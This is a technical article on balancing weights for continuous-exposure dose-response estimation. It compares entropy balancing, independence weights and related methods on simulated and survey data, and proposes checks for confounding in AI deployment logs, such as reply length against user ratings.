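Vegetabile and colleagues generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases. Each case has three covariates, two normally distributed (X₁ and X₂) and one binary. The exposure has many low values and a long upper tail, and it tends to be higher the further X₁ and X₂ are from zero. The outcome depends on the covariates, on the exposure, and on the exposure multiplied by X₁² + X₂². The true dose-response curve rises until the exposure reaches about 20 and then falls. The raw data instead trend upward, because cases with high exposures also tend to have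 large values of X₁² + X₂², which raise the outcome.

They estimated the curve by local linear regression, which fits a separate line around each exposure level, and compared it with the true curve for exposures from 0 to 45.

| Moments balanced | Average bias | Mean squared error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unweighted) | 2.56 | 17.4 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 4.0 | 737 |
| 2 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 464 |
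| 3 | −0.13 | 0.57 | 406 |
| 4 | −0.17 | 0.70 | 385 |

The unweighted bias is larger than the range of the true curve, which stays between about 0 and 2.2. Balancing the first moment removes a little over half of that bias. It decorrelates the exposure from X₁ and X₂ but not from their squares, which cause much of the confounding. Balancing the second moment also decorrelates the exposure from the squares. Balancing further moments removes little more confounding but shrinks the effective sample, which makes the estimates noisier, so the mean squared error rises again.

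In a second version of the simulation, the exposure had no effect, so the true curve was flat. The average bias was 1.13 without weights, 0.81 with one moment balanced and −0.10 with two. An analyst who balanced only the first moment would have kept about 70% of the bias while seeing zero correlation between the exposure and every covariate.

Vegetabile and colleagues also tested confidence intervals from the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement and repeats the analysis on each. They re-estimated the weights for every sample and set the intervals at two standard errors on either side of the estimated curve. Where exposures were common, the intervals were slightly too wide and contained the true value in more than 95% of runs. Towards the tails they contained it in fewer than 95%, because few cases had such exposures and the estimate itself may have been biased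 there. When the exposure had no effect, coverage also fell below 95% at some exposure levels.

### Smokers with the medical bills of non-smokers

Confounding in a fully simulated dataset may be simpler than real confounding, so Tübbicke kept the real covariates and exposures of the 9,408 current and former smokers and replaced only the outcome. The data come from a 1987 American survey of medical spending. The exposure is the logarithm of pack-years (packs smoked per day multiplied by years of smoking). Tübbicke matched each smoker to the most similar of 9,804 non-smokers and substituted that person's medical spending. A non-smoker's spending cannot depend on how much somebody else smoked, so the true curve is flat, but spending still varies with age, income and other covariates, with whatever complexity the real relationship has.

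Before weighting, the exposure's correlation with age was 0.47, and the average absolute correlation across the covariate terms was 0.12. Entropy balancing reduced all of these correlations to zero, regardless of p, the highest power of the exposure it balanced. Tübbicke then drew 200 samples from the matched data, computed new weights for each and fitted a cubic curve. The average absolute bias was 270 dollars without weights, 226 with p = 1, 86 with p = 2 and 113 with p = 3.

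Removing every correlation thus removed only about a sixth of the bias. With p = 1, the weights remove any linear relationship between the exposure and each covariate term. If spending were a linear function of those terms, a straight line fitted to the weighted data would be flat, as it should be. But the weights don't restrict how the covariates vary with the square or cube of the exposure. Average age, for example, could still be higher among both the lightest and the heaviest smokers than among those in between. A cubic curve can fit this pattern and attribute to smoking a difference that is due to age. Tübbicke checked for such curved relationships and found substantial ones for some covariates at p = 1, but only negligible ones at p = 3.

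The rise from 86 to 113 between p = 2 and p = 3 probably means little. All 200 samples came from one matched dataset, so any chance association between spending and smoking in that dataset appears in the results as bias. The reported errors imply that the estimates varied between samples by roughly 115 dollars at p = 2 and 165 at p = 3, and chance in a single dataset could easily produce deviations of 86 and 113. It could not easily produce the 226 at p = 1, where the variation was about 140. (This comparison is a calculation from the published averages.)

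### Good balance, doubtful conclusion

Both tests rule out unmeasured confounders by design, but the study by Vegetabile and colleagues of adolescents in treatment for substance use could not rule them out. The programme recommended 14 sessions over three months, but clinicians could add more, and the adolescents received between 4 and 79, counting three months of follow-on care. The outcomes, measured six months after the start, were a score for emotional problems and whether the patient was in recovery, meaning living in the community and free of substance use and related problems for the past month.

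The weighting did as well as it could on its diagnostics. Every weighted correlation between a covariate and the number of sessions was zero to two decimal places, the covariates' means and standard deviations barely changed, and the effective sample size stayed above 2,000. In the estimated curves, patients with a moderate number of sessions did best on both outcomes, and those with very few or very many did worse. If the upper half of the curve were read causally, it would mean that additional therapy harms people.

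Vegetabile and colleagues did not believe that reading. Clinicians adjusted the number of sessions as treatment went on, so patients who were hard to treat probably accumulated sessions, while those with few sessions may never have engaged with the treatment. What clinicians learned during treatment influenced both the exposure and the outcome, but the baseline covariates did not include it. Ten sessions could also consist of quite different procedures for different patients, so the same number of sessions did not mean the same treatment. Vegetabile and colleagues recommended using the results mainly to generate hypotheses.

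Checking balance on recorded covariates does not detect this kind of failure. The same failure can occur with a deployed model whose exposure builds up over time, such as the total length of a conversation that continues for as long as the user is struggling.

### Propensity scores tuned for balance

Other methods use different criteria to set the weights. The conventional approach computes stabilised weights from a regression with normal errors, which is fitted to predict the exposure as well as possible in the hope that the weights will also balance the covariates.

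Covariate-balancing propensity scores keep a model of the exposure's density, but *Beyond the Null Effect* describes them as estimating it from conditions that directly target balance. The analyst chooses the model's parameters so that the resulting weights leave little correlation between exposure and covariates. A nonparametric version drops the density model and finds the weights directly, with a setting for how much correlation may remain. It is therefore closely related to entropy balancing.

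Generalized boosted models predict the average exposure with a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The analyst stops adding trees when the average weighted correlation is lowest, so balance determines only the number of trees. The weights still come from an assumed normal density around the prediction.

Tübbicke ran all of these on the smokers. The last two columns are in dollars and refer to the cubic curve.

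| Method | Mean absolute correlation | Largest weight, % of total | Absolute bias | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.12 | 0.01 | 270 | 279 |
| Regression with normal density | 0.16 | 7.1 | 407 | 581 |
| Covariate-balancing score, parametric | 0.03 | 12.9 | 272 | 883 |
| Covariate-balancing score, nonparametric | 0.08 | 6.6 | 172 | 390 |
| Boosted model | 0.04 | 0.7 | 223 | 274 |
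| Entropy balancing, p = 1 | 0.00 | 0.4 | 226 | 267 |
| Entropy balancing, p = 2 | 0.00 | 0.8 | 86 | 144 |
| Entropy balancing, p = 3 | 0.00 | 1.4 | 113 | 200 |

The conventional weights performed worse than no weights. The parametric covariate-balancing score removed most of the correlation, but it did so by giving one person almost 13% of the total weight, and its estimates had the largest error in the table. The correlation left after weighting was a poor predictor of the remaining bias. The nonparametric score left more correlation than the boosted model or entropy balancing with p = 1, but had less bias than either. Its estimates varied so much between samples that its overall error was still larger than theirs, and computing its weights took up to 17 minutes.

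In the simulation by Vegetabile and colleagues, the nonparametric score came closer to entropy balancing. With two moments balanced, its average bias was 0.21, similar in size to the −0.17 of entropy balancing. But its effective sample size was only 244, compared with 464 for entropy balancing, and its mean squared error was 1.33, compared with 0.36. When they fitted a curve of the correct form instead of a local regression, the gap in mean squared error narrowed, with 0.42 for the nonparametric score and 0.23 for entropy balancing.

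### Weights that target independence

All the methods so far target a list of correlations that someone has to choose. Huling, Greifer and Chen (2021), in *Independence weights for causal inference with continuous treatments*, instead target independence between the covariates and the exposure. They split the error of a weighted dose-response estimate into parts, most of which shrink as the sample grows and the local regression uses narrower neighbourhoods. The part that need not shrink depends on the gap between the weighted joint distribution of covariates and exposure and the distribution they would have if they were independent. Good weights should therefore close that gap, whatever the outcome.

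To measure the gap they use distance covariance. If two variables are related in any way, linear or not, the distances between pairs of records in one variable carry information about the distances in the other. For weights that average 1, the weighted version is

V(w) = (1/n²) Σₖ Σₗ wₖ wₗ Cₖₗ Bₖₗ

Here Cₖₗ is the distance between the covariates of records k and l, minus the average distance from each of the two records to all records, plus the average distance over all pairs. Bₖₗ is the same quantity for the exposure. With equal weights and unlimited data, V is zero only if the two are independent. Unequal weights could also make it zero by distorting the separate distributions of X and A, so the full criterion adds two penalties:

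D(w) = V(w) + E_X(w) + E_A(w)

E_X and E_A measure how far weighting has moved the distributions of the covariates and the exposure, respectively, from the original distributions. Huling and colleagues prove that D(w) is zero exactly when the weighted covariates and exposure are independent and both keep their original distributions. The independence weights are the non-negative weights that minimise D(w).

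The reply-length example shows the difference from a list of correlations. Hard questions tended to get short or long replies, the correlation was zero, and entropy balancing with p = 1 changed nothing. With difficulty coded as 0 or 1, D is about 0.036 at equal weights, so the criterion registers the dependence. It falls to zero at the weights that entropy balancing found only after the analyst had added a constraint on the square of the length. (The calculation is not from the paper.)

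The main theoretical result is that, given overlap and finite average distances, the exposure and the covariates approach full independence in the weighted data as the sample grows, without anyone having to choose which moments to balance. If no confounder is missing and the curves are smooth, the estimated dose-response curve also converges on the true one. With a small added penalty on the squares of the weights, it converges at the same rate as an ordinary local regression on unconfounded data.

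Independence weights are hard to compute for a large deployment log because their formula compares every record with every other. A log of a million records involves a trillion pairwise distances. Entropy balancing needs only one multiplier per constraint, however long the log is. An operator with a large log would have to compute independence weights on subsamples or find an approximation.

### Where entropy balancing loses

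Huling and colleagues tested their weights on the same smoking survey, this time with simulated outcomes. They kept the real covariates and pack-years, invented 100 rules for how the outcome depends on them, and drew 1,000 samples under each rule. With 3,200 people per sample, the average absolute bias was 11.2 without weights. Entropy balancing reduced it to 9.0 when it decorrelated the exposure from the covariates alone, and to 8.2 when it included the squares of continuous covariates. Adding products of pairs of covariates as well raised the bias to 11.0, hardly better than no weighting. A boosted model reduced the bias to 7.7, and independence weights reduced it to 2.8. Combining the independence weights with a regression model of the outcome reduced it to 1.8.

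In small samples, entropy balancing often had no solution. With 100 people, every version failed in more than three quarters of the runs. The version with products of covariates failed that often in samples of up to 800, and at 1,600 its error was more than twenty times that of the simplest version.

This comparison may overstate how far entropy balancing fell behind. As Huling and colleagues describe them, the three versions differed only in which functions of the covariates they balanced, and all used only the first power of the exposure. The comparison therefore omits the version with the second power, which Tübbicke had found made the difference on the same survey. Each team's own proposal also tended to do best in that team's tests. But when Huling and colleagues repeated the simulation that Vegetabile and colleagues had designed, independence weights did best there too, at every sample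 size.

They also analysed the records of 4,933 intensive-care patients on mechanical ventilation. The exposure was the power of the ventilator, which doctors set using guidelines that combine many measurements, and there were 97 covariate terms. The criterion D fell from 21.0 without weights to 1.1 with the simplest entropy balancing and 0.2 with independence weights, both with an effective sample size of about 2,200. Independence weights minimise D, so they were certain to do at least as well on that measure. It is more telling that entropy balancing got worse when squared terms were added, with D rising to 4.3 and the effective sample size falling to 478.

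The analysts could not find weights that balanced products of covariates, even when they allowed correlations of up to 0.1. This is unsurprising, because the 97 terms have up to 4,656 pairwise products, and each product needs one constraint to decorrelate it from the exposure and another to preserve its mean. Balancing them all could take more than 9,000 constraints for only 4,933 patients. The boosted model left D at 13.0 here, so its advantage over entropy balancing among the smokers did not carry over to this dataset.

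### Learning the base weights

Bahadori and colleagues keep entropy balancing but replace the usual equal base weights with learned ones. They call this end-to-end balancing because they train the base weights to make the final estimate accurate.

The accuracy of the estimated dose-response curve is unknown for the real outcome, so the procedure uses simulated outcomes. It keeps the real covariates and exposures, draws a dose-response curve at random and generates outcomes from it. A small neural network computes a base weight for each record from the estimated density of its exposure, both overall and given its covariates. Entropy balancing turns these into final weights, a weighted regression estimates the curve, and the procedure adjusts the network to bring the estimate closer to the curve it drew. After many rounds, the analyst applies the network to the real outcomes. The procedure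 fits the weights on one part of the data and evaluates them on another to avoid bias from using the same records twice.

In 100 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases with a linear effect, the average error of entropy balancing was 0.63 with equal base weights and 0.30 with learned base weights. With a curved effect, learned base weights reduced the average error from 0.42 to 0.25. The error was still 0.25 when the invented curves were all straight lines and the true one was a cubic, so the procedure did not depend on guessing the right kind of curve.

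Some of end-to-end balancing's gain came from stricter balance rather than from its learned base weights. Both methods allowed approximate balance, but the invented outcomes gave end-to-end balancing a better way to set how strict the balance should be. The resulting penalty was 16, compared with 100 for ordinary entropy balancing. The experiments also decorrelated only the first power of the exposure, so they don't show how much learned base weights would add when higher powers are decorrelated too (p ≥ 2).

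A simpler variant used estimated stabilised weights as base weights, without any learning. Its error was 0.41 in the linear case, where it captured a good part of the improvement, and 0.40 in the curved case, where it captured little. Bahadori and colleagues did not test exact logged densities, which the operator of a deployed model could use instead of estimated ones.

### A different target population

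The most recent comparison concerns data from one population and a question about another. Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Causal Generalization of Continuous Treatment Effects under Covariate Shift*, assume a source sample with covariates, exposures and outcomes, and a target sample with covariates only. The ideal weight is then the stabilised weight multiplied by a second ratio:

w(a, x) = [p(a) / p(a | x)] · [p_target(x) / p_source(x)]

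The first factor removes confounding, and the second makes the source cases resemble the target population. Cheng and Chen obtain both at once by changing the criterion for the independence weights so that it pulls the covariates towards their distribution in the target sample rather than keeping them at their distribution in the source sample. In their simulations, the new weights gave less bias and overall error than entropy balancing, propensity-score weights and the original independence weights at every sample size tested.

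Entropy balancing does worse here mainly because its usual form preserves the covariate means of the source sample, and so estimates the source population's curve rather than the target population's. An analyst could make the comparison fairer with a small change to the constraints, requiring the weighted means to equal those of the target sample.

A lender could use weights of this form to estimate how interest rates affect default among all applicants, correcting in one step for both how the model set rates and how it selected borrowers. This requires that every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, and that accepted and rejected applicants with the same covariates would on average respond alike to a given rate.

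## How would one check a deployment log for confounding with these weights?

One would estimate the dose-response curve twice from the same log, once with equal weights and once with entropy-balancing weights, and see whether the two curves differ. This check is a proposal. Its steps come from statistical work on other kinds of data, and no published study appears to have carried it out for a continuous exposure in a deployment log.

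### The closest published work

Researchers have used entropy-based balancing weights on recommender data, but with a binary exposure. In *Debiased Collaborative Filtering with Kernel-Based Causal Balancing* (2024), the exposure is whether a user rated an item. Rated items are not a random sample, so the weights make the rated user-item pairs resemble all pairs. This corrects for selection rather than for confounding of a continuous exposure. In one test, the model was trained on 6,960 biased ratings from 290 users and tested on 4,640 unbiased ratings from the same users. The chance that it ranked an item the user liked above one the user disliked was 0.703 without weights, 0.717 with ordinary inverse-propensity weights, 0.726 with an earlier method that balanced hand-picked functions of the covariates, and 0.732 when an algorithm picked the functions.

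Sondhi, Arbour and Dimmery (2019), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation in General Action Spaces*, do handle continuous exposures, but their aim is to estimate how a different policy would have performed. They pair each logged case with the action that the proposed policy would take, and train a classifier to tell these pairs from the logged ones. The classifier's odds that a pair came from the proposed policy then serve as its weight. If the "proposed policy" simply drew an exposure at random from the whole log, whatever the case, the odds would estimate the stabilised weight. (This special case is an inference from their construction.)

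### The steps

1. Choose one number as the exposure and write down the causal question about it.
2. List the covariates that the model had before it acted, and leave out anything the exposure could have changed.
3. Fit the weights without looking at the outcomes.
4. Test whether any covariate still varies with the exposure in the weighted log.
5. Estimate the dose-response curve with and without the weights, using the same regression method and the same amount of smoothing.
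6. Bootstrap the difference. For each resample of the log, refit the weights, estimate both curves again and record the gap between them at each exposure level.

The first step is to decide which causal quantity to estimate. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) argue that a monitoring team must start here, because the decision determines what data it needs and what it has to assume. They discuss an algorithm that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its correct warnings look wrong when follow-up appointments succeed, as they did after treatment in the intensive-care example. For reply length, the question could be how the average rating would change if every reply had a given length. The answer would apply only to the kinds of case in the log, which may not be typical. Feng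 and colleagues mention, for example, that clinicians may consult an algorithm only about difficult patients.

### An example with reply length

Let A be the length of a model's reply and X the difficulty of the task, both standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1. The model writes more when the task is harder, and the correlation between A and X is 0.4. Users' ratings follow

Y = 0.2A − X + noise

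where the noise is independent of A and X and has variance 1. Making a reply one standard deviation longer therefore raises its rating by 0.2.

In the raw log, longer replies have lower ratings, even though length itself raises ratings by 0.2 per standard deviation. Replies that are one standard deviation longer answer tasks that are on average 0.4 standard deviations harder, which lowers their ratings by 0.4, so the slope of rating on length is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. Entropy-balancing weights remove the covariance between length and difficulty, so the weighted slope is 0.2. A successor model trained on the raw log without difficulty as an input would learn that longer replies lower ratings.

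The gap of −0.4 is the correlation of difficulty with length (0.4) multiplied by the effect of difficulty on ratings (−1), so there would be no gap if either were zero. Comparing the curves therefore gives information that a table of covariate balance cannot, because a covariate can be strongly related to the exposure without confounding the result if it has no effect on the outcome.

The bootstrap has to estimate the standard error of the difference between the raw and weighted slopes. With 1,000 records, the standard error is about 0.043 for the raw slope and 0.041 for the weighted one. The standard error of their difference is 0.039, smaller than the 0.059 one would get by treating them as estimates from separate datasets, because both slopes come from the same records and share much of their error. These figures are direct calculations for weights that fix the means and the covariance.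 If each user contributes many records, the bootstrap should resample users rather than records, since one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

With a million records, the standard error would be about 0.001, so a gap far too small to affect a successor would be statistically significant. An operator with a large log should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter.

### Which covariates to include

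The weights should balance confounders but not mediators. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (Ge, Cai and colleagues, 2025) defines a mediator as a variable that the exposure influences and that in turn influences the outcome.

Reading time is a mediator in the example. Suppose a longer reply raises the rating by 0.3 through its content but lowers it by 0.1 because it takes longer to read, for a total effect of 0.2. If the analyst balanced both difficulty and reading time, the weights would block the path through reading time, and the weighted slope would be 0.3. The check would then show a gap of 0.1 even in a log with no confounding. Timestamps resolve most such cases, because a fact recorded before the model began its reply cannot be a result of that reply.

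Some facts that precede the exposure still do not belong on the list. Suppose the operator randomly assigned users different length limits, and the assigned limit has a correlation of 0.5 with reply length. The limit affects ratings only through length, so it is an instrumental variable. Balancing it would remove the unconfounded variation in length that the experiment created. By the formula for normal variables, the effective sample size would fall from 84% to 59% of the log. Any bias from unrecorded confounders would grow by about 42%, because their influence would make up a larger share of the remaining variation. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* (2024) lists the inclusion of such variables among the sources of bias that remain after adjustment.

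### Testing balance with pseudo-outcomes

The balance test described earlier uses each covariate in turn as a pseudo-outcome, whose weighted curve against the exposure should be flat. Tübbicke regresses each covariate on the first four powers of the exposure and looks at R², the share of the covariate's variance that the regression explains. In the reply-length example, R² is 16% in the raw log and should be close to zero in the weighted log. It will not be exactly zero because, as a rule of thumb, chance alone produces an R² of about the number of terms divided by the effective sample size, which is 0.5% for four terms and 840 effective records.

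The higher powers are the informative terms in this test, because the constraints already make the linear term zero. Tübbicke applies the same test to products of pairs of covariates, which would detect a model that writes at length only for hard tasks in one language. If a curve isn't flat, the analyst can add covariate terms as well as higher powers of the exposure.

Common thresholds for balance may be too lenient for this purpose. Vegetabile and colleagues relay a suggestion that weighted correlations below 0.1 are acceptable. In the example, a remaining correlation of 0.1 between length and difficulty would bias the slope by about 0.1, half of the true effect. They also check that weighting has not changed the distribution of any variable, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions before and after weighting. In their experience, values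 below 0.1 are common and usually reflect small differences in the tails. But when the weights fix only the means and the covariance, the statistic for difficulty in the example is 0.02, even though the variance of difficulty has shrunk by 16%.

The classifier that Sondhi and colleagues use suggests a test that needs no list of powers. Make a second copy of the log and shuffle the exposures among its records, so that exposure and covariates are independent. Then train a classifier to distinguish the shuffled copy from the weighted log. If it does no better than chance on records it has not seen, the weighted log contains no dependence that this classifier can find. (This test is also an inference from their method.)

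When adding terms, it makes sense to start with those that predict the outcome. *Debiased Collaborative Filtering with Kernel-Based Causal Balancing* proves that the weighted training loss is unbiased if the model's prediction errors are a linear combination of the balanced functions. Its algorithm therefore finds the functions that best account for the current model's errors and balances those. Choosing functions this way uses the outcomes, so the analyst can no longer fix the weights before seeing any results. To avoid this, the analyst could choose the functions on one half of the log and run the check on the other.

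The weights and tests apply to one exposure at a time. *Beyond the Null Effect* repeats its balance diagnostics for each teaching score it studies, and an operator interested in both the length and the tone of replies would need separate weights and tests for each.

### Retraining with and without the weights

The same weights can enter the training of a successor. An ordinary regression model minimises the sum of its squared errors, and a weighted one minimises

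Σᵢ wᵢ (Yᵢ − f(Aᵢ, Xᵢ))²

where f is the model's prediction. Liu, Park and Chen (2026), in *Weighted Spline-Expanded Networks with Distributional Balancing for Continuous Treatment Effects*, train a neural network with this loss, using the independence weights of Huling and colleagues. To estimate the dose-response curve, they set the exposure to a given level for every record and average the network's predictions. Entropy-balancing weights could be used in the same way.

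An operator could train two successors that differ only in whether their loss uses the weights. If both are given reply length but not difficulty, the unweighted successor learns a slope of −0.2 and the weighted one learns a slope of 0.2. If a product team considered shortening every reply by one standard deviation, the unweighted successor would predict that ratings would rise by 0.2, but they would fall by 0.2, as the weighted successor predicts. The unweighted successor would therefore get the sign wrong for what Boeken and colleagues call the retraining effect, which is the change in the average outcome when a retrained model replaces the current one.

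A routine offline test would make the wrong successor look better. On held-out records from the same log, the unweighted successor has a mean squared error of 1.84 and the weighted one 2.00, because short replies are associated with high ratings in that log. On traffic with randomly chosen reply lengths, the weighted successor's error is still 2.00, but the unweighted one's rises to 2.16. The comparison therefore needs either a small randomised sample, like the one at Pinterest, or held-out records that are also given balancing weights.

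If both successors also take difficulty as an input, they agree, because an unweighted regression on length and difficulty already recovers the slope of 0.2. The log may therefore still be confounded when the successors agree, since the unweighted successor may have had the inputs to adjust for the confounding. It loses that adjustment when a feature is removed, as in the example by Merkov and colleagues.

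Liu, Park and Chen accept that, in theory, including the covariates as inputs deals with confounding. They use weights anyway because a network trained on a finite log may be wrong where records are scarce, for instance on long replies to easy tasks. Averaging the network's predictions over all cases at one length relies on its accuracy for these rare combinations. Weighting gives these combinations more influence in training but makes training noisier. Liu, Park and Chen also add a correction to the loss that makes the estimated curve doubly robust.

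### What a gap shows, and what its absence leaves open

If the balance tests pass and the gap is larger than its bootstrap error, the listed covariates confound the log, but the weighted curve may still be wrong. Suppose users who supply more background information get longer replies and also give higher ratings, but the operator has not recorded background as a covariate. Suppose also that background has a correlation of 0.25 with length and none with difficulty, and that it raises ratings by 1.2 per standard deviation. The raw slope is then 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1. Balancing difficulty removes the −0.4 but increases the bias due to background from 0.3 to 0.36, so the weighted slope is 0.56. The check correctly finds that difficulty confounds the log, but the weighted slope is further from the true 0.2 than the raw slope is, because the two biases had partly cancelled.

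The absence of a gap is harder to interpret. There may be no confounding, or the confounder may be missing from the list of covariates. For example, if the operator had recorded the user's language but not the difficulty of the task, and language had no relation to length, both slopes would be −0.2. The weights may also have balanced the wrong moments, as in the earlier example where hard questions got either short or long replies and the weights stayed equal. The pseudo-outcome test would have detected this last problem by showing that difficulty fell and then rose with length, but it cannot detect a covariate that nobody recorded.

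Two recorded confounders can also cancel each other, leaving no gap in the overall curve. A successor trained on the full log might then look sound, but it would make errors once the traffic changed and one of the confounders became more common. Balancing the confounders one at a time would reveal the cancellation.

### Negative-control outcomes

A negative-control outcome is one that the exposure cannot have affected but that shares the real outcome's other causes. If it still varies with the exposure after weighting, some bias remains. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* uses 49 such outcomes in a comparison of the blood thinners dabigatran and warfarin. The two drugs should not affect any of these outcomes differently, so the true difference was presumably zero for each. The spread of the 49 estimates around zero therefore approximates the bias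 left after adjustment.

In a deployment log, a negative control could be how completely a user had filled in a profile at sign-up, provided the model never saw the profile. Reply length cannot change profile completeness, which probably correlates with how much background the user supplies in a request. The regression is the same as for a pseudo-outcome, but it tests whether the list of covariates was complete, because profile completeness was kept out of the balancing. A pseudo-outcome is a covariate that the weights have balanced, so it tests the weights.

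Suppose profile completeness has a correlation of 0.6 with background and no other link to length or difficulty. After balancing difficulty, its slope on reply length is 0.18 when it should be zero. With 1,000 records, that is more than four standard errors. If the correlation with background were only 0.1, the slope would be 0.03, less than one standard error, and the test would probably miss the confounding. *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects* (2018) recommends a negative control that is strongly associated with the confounder. Its method uses negative controls to remove the bias rather than only detect it. In its simulations, the estimates were more variable than ordinary ones when the association was weak and less variable when it was moderate or strong.

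A flat curve for a negative control rules out only confounders that influence that control. Good negative controls are also hard to find, because a variable that predicts ratings well is often one the model uses. In that case, the variable is itself a confounder and belongs among the balanced covariates.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis estimates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result. In the original example, where difficulty was the only confounder, the weighted slope was 0.2. Suppose that length has no effect and that a hidden factor unrelated to difficulty produced the whole slope. If that factor had a correlation of 0.4 with length, the same as difficulty has, it would have to raise ratings by 0.42 per standard deviation, which is a little over two fifths of difficulty's influence. The operator can then consider whether any input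 to the model could plausibly be that important.

This calculation assumes linear relationships. According to *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025), most sensitivity methods deal with binary exposures, and most of those for continuous exposures put bounds on the dose-response curve. A common approach is to assume that knowing the hidden confounder would change the density of any exposure level, given the covariates, by at most a factor of γ. The analyst computes the highest and lowest curves compatible with that limit, then raises γ until the conclusion no longer holds. *Fast convergence rates for dose-response estimation* (2022) shows how to estimate such bounds with flexible regression methods.

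*Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025) lets the limit vary with the exposure level. This would suit a log in which unrecorded inputs mattered mainly for very long replies. The bounds depend on the tails of the outcome's distribution, and estimating them takes more data as the limit loosens. That should be less of a problem for ratings on a five-point scale than for revenue, where a few customers may account for much of the total.

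If the slope matters more than the whole curve, *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* gives explicit formulas for bounds on the slope, for both continuous and binary outcomes. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for weighting estimators result in more informative bounds* (2022) limits how much the distribution of the weights would change if the omitted confounder had been available. This gives narrower bounds than assuming the worst possible error for every record.

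### When the log contains the probabilities

Many deployed systems choose at random among possible actions and record the probability of the action they took. Inverse-propensity weighting uses these probabilities to estimate how a new policy would have performed. It weights each record by the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's. The stabilised weight is the special case in which the new policy draws from the overall distribution of exposures, regardless of the covariates.

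The operator does not need to estimate weights from covariates if the recorded density is exact, accounts for every input the policy used, and is never very small. Weights based on such a density also balance inputs that nobody stored. In the example with unrecorded background, weighting by the logged density would give a slope of 0.2 in a large log, while balancing difficulty alone gives 0.56.

Probabilities that ignore some of the inputs lose this advantage, and the usual diagnostics do not reveal it. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, study what happens when an analyst estimates the probabilities by counting how often each action occurs. In one version of their example, half of the users always click the first of two items and the other half never do, while everyone clicks the second item 70% of the time. The old policy has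 access to each user's group and shows the better item for that group in 90% of cases. Showing everyone the first item would get clicks from 50% of users, and showing everyone the second would get clicks from 70%. But in the log, users clicked the first item 90% of the time, because the policy mostly showed it to those who like it. Weights based on overall frequencies leave that figure unchanged, so the analyst picks the wrong item.

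The log passes two standard diagnostics in this situation. One compares the recorded probabilities with the frequencies of the actions, and these match by construction. The other checks that the weights average 1, which Jeunen and London prove is true for any new policy.

Sondhi and colleagues give two reasons why usable probabilities are often unavailable. With continuous or high-dimensional actions, drawing an action from a policy can be much easier than computing the action's density. The logged behaviour may also come from rules that engineers wrote for particular situations, perhaps with some randomisation from an A/B test. In both cases, balancing weights need only the covariates and the exposures.

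The log may also record the probability of something other than the exposure. For example, a recommender might log the probability of the entire page it displayed when the exposure is the position of one item. The probability of that position is the sum of the probabilities of every page that would have put the item there, and there may be too many pages to add up. If the old model still runs, the operator can estimate the exposure's density by giving the model the same inputs repeatedly and recording the exposure each time. Otherwise, balancing is the practical choice.

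Extreme probabilities cause a different problem, because a few records can dominate the estimate even in a very large log. In the normal example, the stabilised weights have infinite variance once the correlation between exposure and covariate reaches 0.5. At a correlation of 0.6, weights that fix only the means and the covariance still leave an effective sample of 64%, but they narrow the range of cases, as described earlier.

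Estimated weights can be more precise than exact ones, as the theory described earlier implies. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2018) found in experiments that probabilities estimated from the log often gave a lower mean squared error than the true ones. Suppose a policy gives hard tasks a short or a long reply with equal probability, and 60 of 100 replies happen to be long. The true probabilities give each record a weight of 2, so the long replies have a total weight of 120 and the short ones 80. Weights based on the observed frequencies give each group a total of 100. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for sequences of decisions, estimation reduces the variance in large samples but increases the bias in small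 ones. The variance falls further as the estimate takes more of the history into account.

Using the stabilised weights as base weights should bring a similar benefit. An operator with exact densities can also run a stronger check by comparing the curve from the logged densities with the curve from balancing the recorded covariates. In the example with unrecorded background, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.56. If the balance tests have passed and the densities are exact, a gap of that size means the policy used a variable that influences ratings but is not among the recorded covariates.

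## Where does overlap fail when the exposure is the model's own behaviour?

An operator can record densities for these stronger checks only if the deployed model's behaviour was partly random. If its policy was deterministic, no weights can separate exposure from covariates, and the usual diagnostics do not always reveal this failure.

### Every record lies on the graph of the policy

If a deterministic policy f sets the exposure A from the covariates X, then A = f(X) and every record lies on the graph of f.

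1. Weights change how much a record counts. They cannot move it or create records elsewhere, so the weighted log lies on the same graph.
2. Among records with covariates x, the exposure is therefore f(x), whatever the weights.
3. If A and X were independent in the weighted log, the exposure would have the same distribution at every x. That distribution consists of the single value f(x), so f(x) would have to be the same for every record with a positive weight.

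Independence is therefore possible only if the exposure does not vary after weighting. Entropy-balancing weights are all positive, so they keep every record, and f would have to be constant over the whole log. A method that allows weights of zero could keep only the records at one exposure level, but these would give a single point on the dose-response curve, and only for the kinds of case that received that level. The stabilised weight is also undefined, because p(a | x) puts all its probability on one value and so has no density to divide by.

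If the covariates are continuous, no two records in a finite log share exactly the same values, so even under a random policy the logged exposures are some function of the covariates. Overlap therefore has to be judged by comparing neighbouring records. Under a random policy, records with nearly identical covariates still have different exposures, whereas under a smooth deterministic policy their exposures are nearly identical too. As the log grows, weights can bring A and X ever closer to independence under the random policy, but under the deterministic one neighbouring records only become more alike. Ring and Schomaker (2025), in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues*, point out that with continuous variables a finite dataset has no records at almost every combination of values, so every estimate has to use records with nearby values.

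Overlap is also called positivity, and *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes deterministic from stochastic positivity. Deterministic positivity fails when a rule excludes an exposure for some kind of case. Stochastic positivity fails when the exposure was possible but the sample contains few or no examples of it. Collecting more data can fix a stochastic failure but not a deterministic one.

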